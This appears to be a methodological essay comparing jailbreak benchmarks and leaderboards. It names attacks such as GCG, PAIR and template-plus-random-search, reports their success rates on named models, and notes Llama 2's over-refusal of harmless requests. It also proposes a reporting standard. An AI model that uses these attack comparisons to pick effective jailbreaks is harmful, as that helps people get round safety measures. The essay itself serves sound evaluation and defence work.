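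Reusing prompts developed on one model to attack others also biases comparisons between them. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, ran the gradient-based attack GCG directly on Vicuna and Llama 2. They couldn't do this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose internals are closed, so they reused the prompts found on Vicuna. GCG succeeded on 3% of requests against Llama 2 and 4% against GPT-4, but these rates aren't directly comparable because only the Llama 2 prompts were optimized for the model they were tested on.

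The MLCommons benchmark has a similar problem. Maple and colleagues chose the settings for each attack by testing them on three models and keeping those that succeeded most often. One of the three, Qwen2.5-7B, later appeared in the ranking. It was also used to write the prompts for one of the 11 attacks. They calculate that removing this attack could lower the model's unsafe rate by at most (1 − R)/10, where R is the rate with all 11 attacks. For R = 40%, that is at most 6 percentage points, and they say that the model's grade would stay the same. But this limit doesn't account for the choice of settings, which may have made the other ten attacks more effective against Qwen2.5-7B too.

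Developers can also train against published prompts. In JailbreakBench, a popular template from a public website succeeded on 90% of requests against Vicuna and on none against Llama 2, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Chao and colleagues think OpenAI had probably patched this template because it was well known. A 0% success rate for this template is therefore weak evidence that a model resists other role-play attacks.

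To check for this, a tester can write new prompts that use the same technique and compare them with the published ones. Suppose the published prompts succeed on 5% of requests against model A and 20% against model B, while the new ones succeed on 25% against both. Model A's lead would then come from exposure to the published prompts. The new prompts have to be about as strong as the published ones, which the tester can check by running both sets on a model released before the published prompts came out.

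### Fixed attacks and adapted attacks

A tester can send every model the same prompts or search for the prompts that work best on each. Fixed prompts are much cheaper, and they allow a paired comparison in which every model receives exactly the same wording. Anyone with the prompts can also repeat the test. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) screened 1,500 fixed attacks on each model. It excluded attacks that search against a live target because running a separate search for every request would have cost too much.

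Their results offer some support for fixed attacks. They assembled 1,000 attacks at random from 67 published or adapted techniques, and an experienced tester put together another 500 by hand. The handmade attacks succeeded much more often, but both sets exposed the same weak points. Across two vulnerable models and five subjects, the success rates of the two sets had a rank correlation of 0.93. But the tester didn't tailor attacks to individual models, so the correlation doesn't show that a search adapted to each model would give the same ranking.

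The argument for adapting attacks to each model is that a real attacker can keep trying until something works. In JailbreakBench, three attacks on Llama 2 had success rates of 0%, 0% and 3%, but a fourth, which combines a handwritten template with a random search, succeeded on 90% of requests. The fourth attack also reversed the ranking of Llama 2 and GPT-4. The rewriting attack PAIR succeeded more often on GPT-4 (34%) than on Llama 2 (0%), while the fourth attack succeeded less often on GPT-4 (78%) than on Llama 2 (90%).

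Newer models show the same pattern. Timm and colleagues found no fixed attack that worked reliably on GPT-5.5, but experts at the UK's AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for it that worked on every hacking request they tried. OpenAI may have fixed that weakness before Timm and colleagues ran their tests. Timm and colleagues also found no reliable fixed attack on Claude Fable 5, but Franco's adaptive search succeeded against it 5% of the time. The two studies used different requests and definitions of success, but a zero success rate with fixed attacks doesn't mean that a determined attacker will fail.

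Attacks adapted to each model make it harder to test models equally. If a search fails on one model, that model may be resistant, or the tester may have spent less time on it or had worse ideas. The random-search attack in JailbreakBench needed an average of 25 queries per request on Llama 2 and about 1,000 on GPT-4. Those counts exclude the work of designing the template and finding a good starting point for the search.

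A reasonable compromise is to adapt the prompts to each model but keep the search procedure the same. The same search program attacks every model, using the same helper model and call limit, and starts each search from scratch. The models' results can still be paired by request. I would trust a ranking most when this test and a fixed set of fresh prompts give the same order.

### Three public comparisons against one checklist

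JailbreakBench dates from 2024 and is now mainly of historical interest. The MLCommons benchmark of October 2026 ranks eight open models. The AI Security Leaderboard, from the research organization FAR.AI, covers the main companies' flagship models, and FAR.AI plans to update it as new models come out.

| | JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues | MLCommons v1.0, Maple and colleagues | AI Security Leaderboard, Timm and colleagues |
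|---|---|---|---|
| Estimand | Share of requests that a named attack breaks | Share of unsafe responses under attack, and the rise from the rate without an attack | Number of fixed attacks that work on at least 75% of a subject's requests |
| Budget | Average queries, for some attacks | One response to each attacked prompt, 11 attacks | 1,000 random and 500 handmade attacks per model |
| Requests | 100 | 264 | 360 |
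| Intervals | None in the main results | None | Yes, for the number of attacks |
| Judge's error rates | Overall | Overall | For each of four models, three of them older versions |
| Model version and settings | Published | Models named, settings kept for auditors | Published |
| Data for each request | Prompts, responses and verdicts published | Available to approved auditors | Public report redacted, full report on request |

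JailbreakBench does best on openness. Its prompts, responses and verdicts are public, so a reader can run the paired test that the main results leave out. The results support claims about particular attacks on particular versions of four old models, but not a general ranking of those models, because the order depends on the attack. Llama 2 also refused more than 60% of a matching set of harmless requests, compared with 9% for Vicuna, so some of its apparent resistance came from refusing too much.

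The MLCommons benchmark reports a "resilience gap", the rise in a model's unsafe response rate under attack. Across the eight models, the rate rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 points. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, which implies an average close to zero for the five larger ones. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without one. Maple and colleagues can't yet say whether these models recognized the attacks, failed to understand the altered prompts or gave answers that the judge misclassified.

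A small resilience gap doesn't necessarily mean a model is safe. If one model's unsafe rate falls from 20% to 18% under attack and another's rises from 1% to 10%, the first has the smaller gap, but the second is safer both with and without the attack. MLCommons bases its grades on a model's unsafe rate divided by that of a reference model, partly to cancel out the judge's errors, but division doesn't cancel false alarms. Suppose two models have true unsafe rates of 5% and 15%, and the judge catches 84% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. The measured rates are 13.7% and 21.1%, so the ratio between them falls from 3 to about 1.5. If the first model were the reference, the second would be graded "Fair" when it should be graded "Poor".

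The baseline figures also rest on few responses. Each hazard has 24 requests, so eight models give 192 responses without an attack, and the 1.56% baseline for violent crime comes from just three unsafe responses. For a single model with a baseline near 11%, the margin of error on 264 requests is about 4 points either way, although pairing may make the margin for its resilience gap smaller. The reported gap of 3.3 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b could therefore easily be noise. MLCommons withheld each model's results by hazard because it couldn't give margins of error, but it published each model's overall grade and gap without them.

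On the AI Security Leaderboard, an attack counts as a "universal jailbreak" if it succeeds on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of five subjects, such as chemical weapons or hacking. To save money, Timm and colleagues first tried each attack on eight requests per subject and dropped it if it failed on more than half. An attack with a true success rate of 75% would pass this screen 97% of the time, so the screen rarely drops an attack that would have qualified.

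Of the 1,000 random attacks, 63 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues use Wilson intervals, which *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) also prefers because the ordinary formula works poorly for rates near 0 or 1. The intervals run from about 50 to 80 attacks for Grok, 11 to 28 for Gemini, and 0 to 4 for the other two. They reflect how the counts might vary with another random set of 1,000 attacks, but not uncertainty about the requests or the judge.

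The judge is the weaker point. Human labellers checked its verdicts on 600 responses and found that it missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. Its miss rate is unknown for the OpenAI and Anthropic models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, because none of their responses were harmful according to the final labels. Labellers had at first marked five GPT-5.5 responses as harmful, all of which the judge had missed, but a second, blind review reclassified all five. That review covered only the cases where the judge and the first labeller disagreed, so it couldn't correct any mistakes they shared.

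FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says the models were tested under "identical conditions", but the full report lists different reasoning levels and output limits. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol started at a lower reasoning level than the others, which should have made them easier to jailbreak, so the difference in reasoning level doesn't explain their better results.

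Developers also compare their own models. TechFeed reported prompt-injection results for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 on the same test with the same number of attempts, which is the right design. But the test has only 28 scenarios. If each carries equal weight, the 3.5-point gap between the models at 15 attempts could come from a single scenario where attacks went from always succeeding to never succeeding. Results for each scenario would show whether the improvement was broad or came from fixing one weakness.

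### Which published claims are sound

Large gaps between models are often reliable, at least for the attacks tested. The leaderboard's gap between Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 is far too large to be due to chance. The people who checked the judge also found no harmful responses among 100 from each of the earlier OpenAI and Anthropic models, so successful attacks that the judge missed probably don't explain the gap. A separate ranking by the security company F5, in *AI Insights August 2026* (2026), also put Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. The subject of the request still matters, since random attacks produced no universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on any of the four models.

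Rankings of models with similar scores are usually unreliable. With a few hundred requests, a gap of two or three points is within the margin of error, even before accounting for uncertainty from the judge or the choice of attacks. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are tied at zero on FAR.AI's leaderboard. The estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak doesn't distinguish them either, because for both models it is only a lower limit of about $14,200.

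Comparisons across papers are weaker still, even for the same model and attack. GCG succeeded on 3% of requests against Llama 2 7B in JailbreakBench and on 18% in Nguyen and colleagues' tests, although those tests ran only half as many search steps. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but differences in requests, judges and sampling settings could. A 15-point gap between two models tested in different papers is therefore very weak evidence that one is easier to jailbreak than the other.

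Comparisons over time fail when the test changes along with the models. In an earlier version of the MLCommons benchmark, the average safety score of 39 text models fell by 19.81 points under attack, according to MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*. The smaller drop of 7.57 points in the new version may not reflect progress, because the models, requests, attacks and judges are all different. The new version's three smaller models still drop by about 21 points on average. MLCommons removed the models' names from the earlier results, so readers can't check whether any model was tested in both versions.

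F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* shows the opposite effect. Between two editions, one Qwen3.5 model's security score fell from 92.37 to 77.58 and another's fell from 91.03 to 73.31. Both models can be downloaded, and a downloaded copy doesn't change. If F5 tested the same copies both times, the drops came from the test or from how F5 ran the models.

Retesting a few unchanged models in every edition solves much of this problem. If their scores fall by 15 points on average, a new model that scores 15 points below last year's leader may be as resistant as that leader. Closed models are less useful for this, because a company can change its filters without changing the model's name.

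### A minimum reporting standard

Publishing harmful prompts can help attackers and lets developers train for the test. A tester can still publish a table of verdicts with a code in place of each request and attack, which lets readers recalculate every rate, interval and ranking. Rerunning the comparison takes the prompts themselves, so the tester should keep them and give independent reviewers controlled access. A report should include:

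- The exact claim, what counts as a success, and the budget at which the claim holds.
- The number of requests, how the tester chose them, and which ones share a topic or template.
- For each attack, its settings, its helper model, when its prompts became public, which models the tester used to develop it, and how much tuning each target received.
- For each model, the exact version, test dates, system prompt, sampling settings, reasoning level, output limit and any filters.
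- The number of attempts on each request, the rule for stopping, and the number of calls to the target and to any helper model.
- The judge's version, instructions and thresholds, with its error rates on human-labelled responses from each model in the ranking.
- One row for every attempt, with codes for the model, request and attack, the attempt number, and the verdict.
- Paired differences with intervals, the number of pairs compared, the correction used, and a range for each model's rank.
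- Results without an attack, refusal rates on harmless requests, and a comparison of one model with itself, which should show no real difference.
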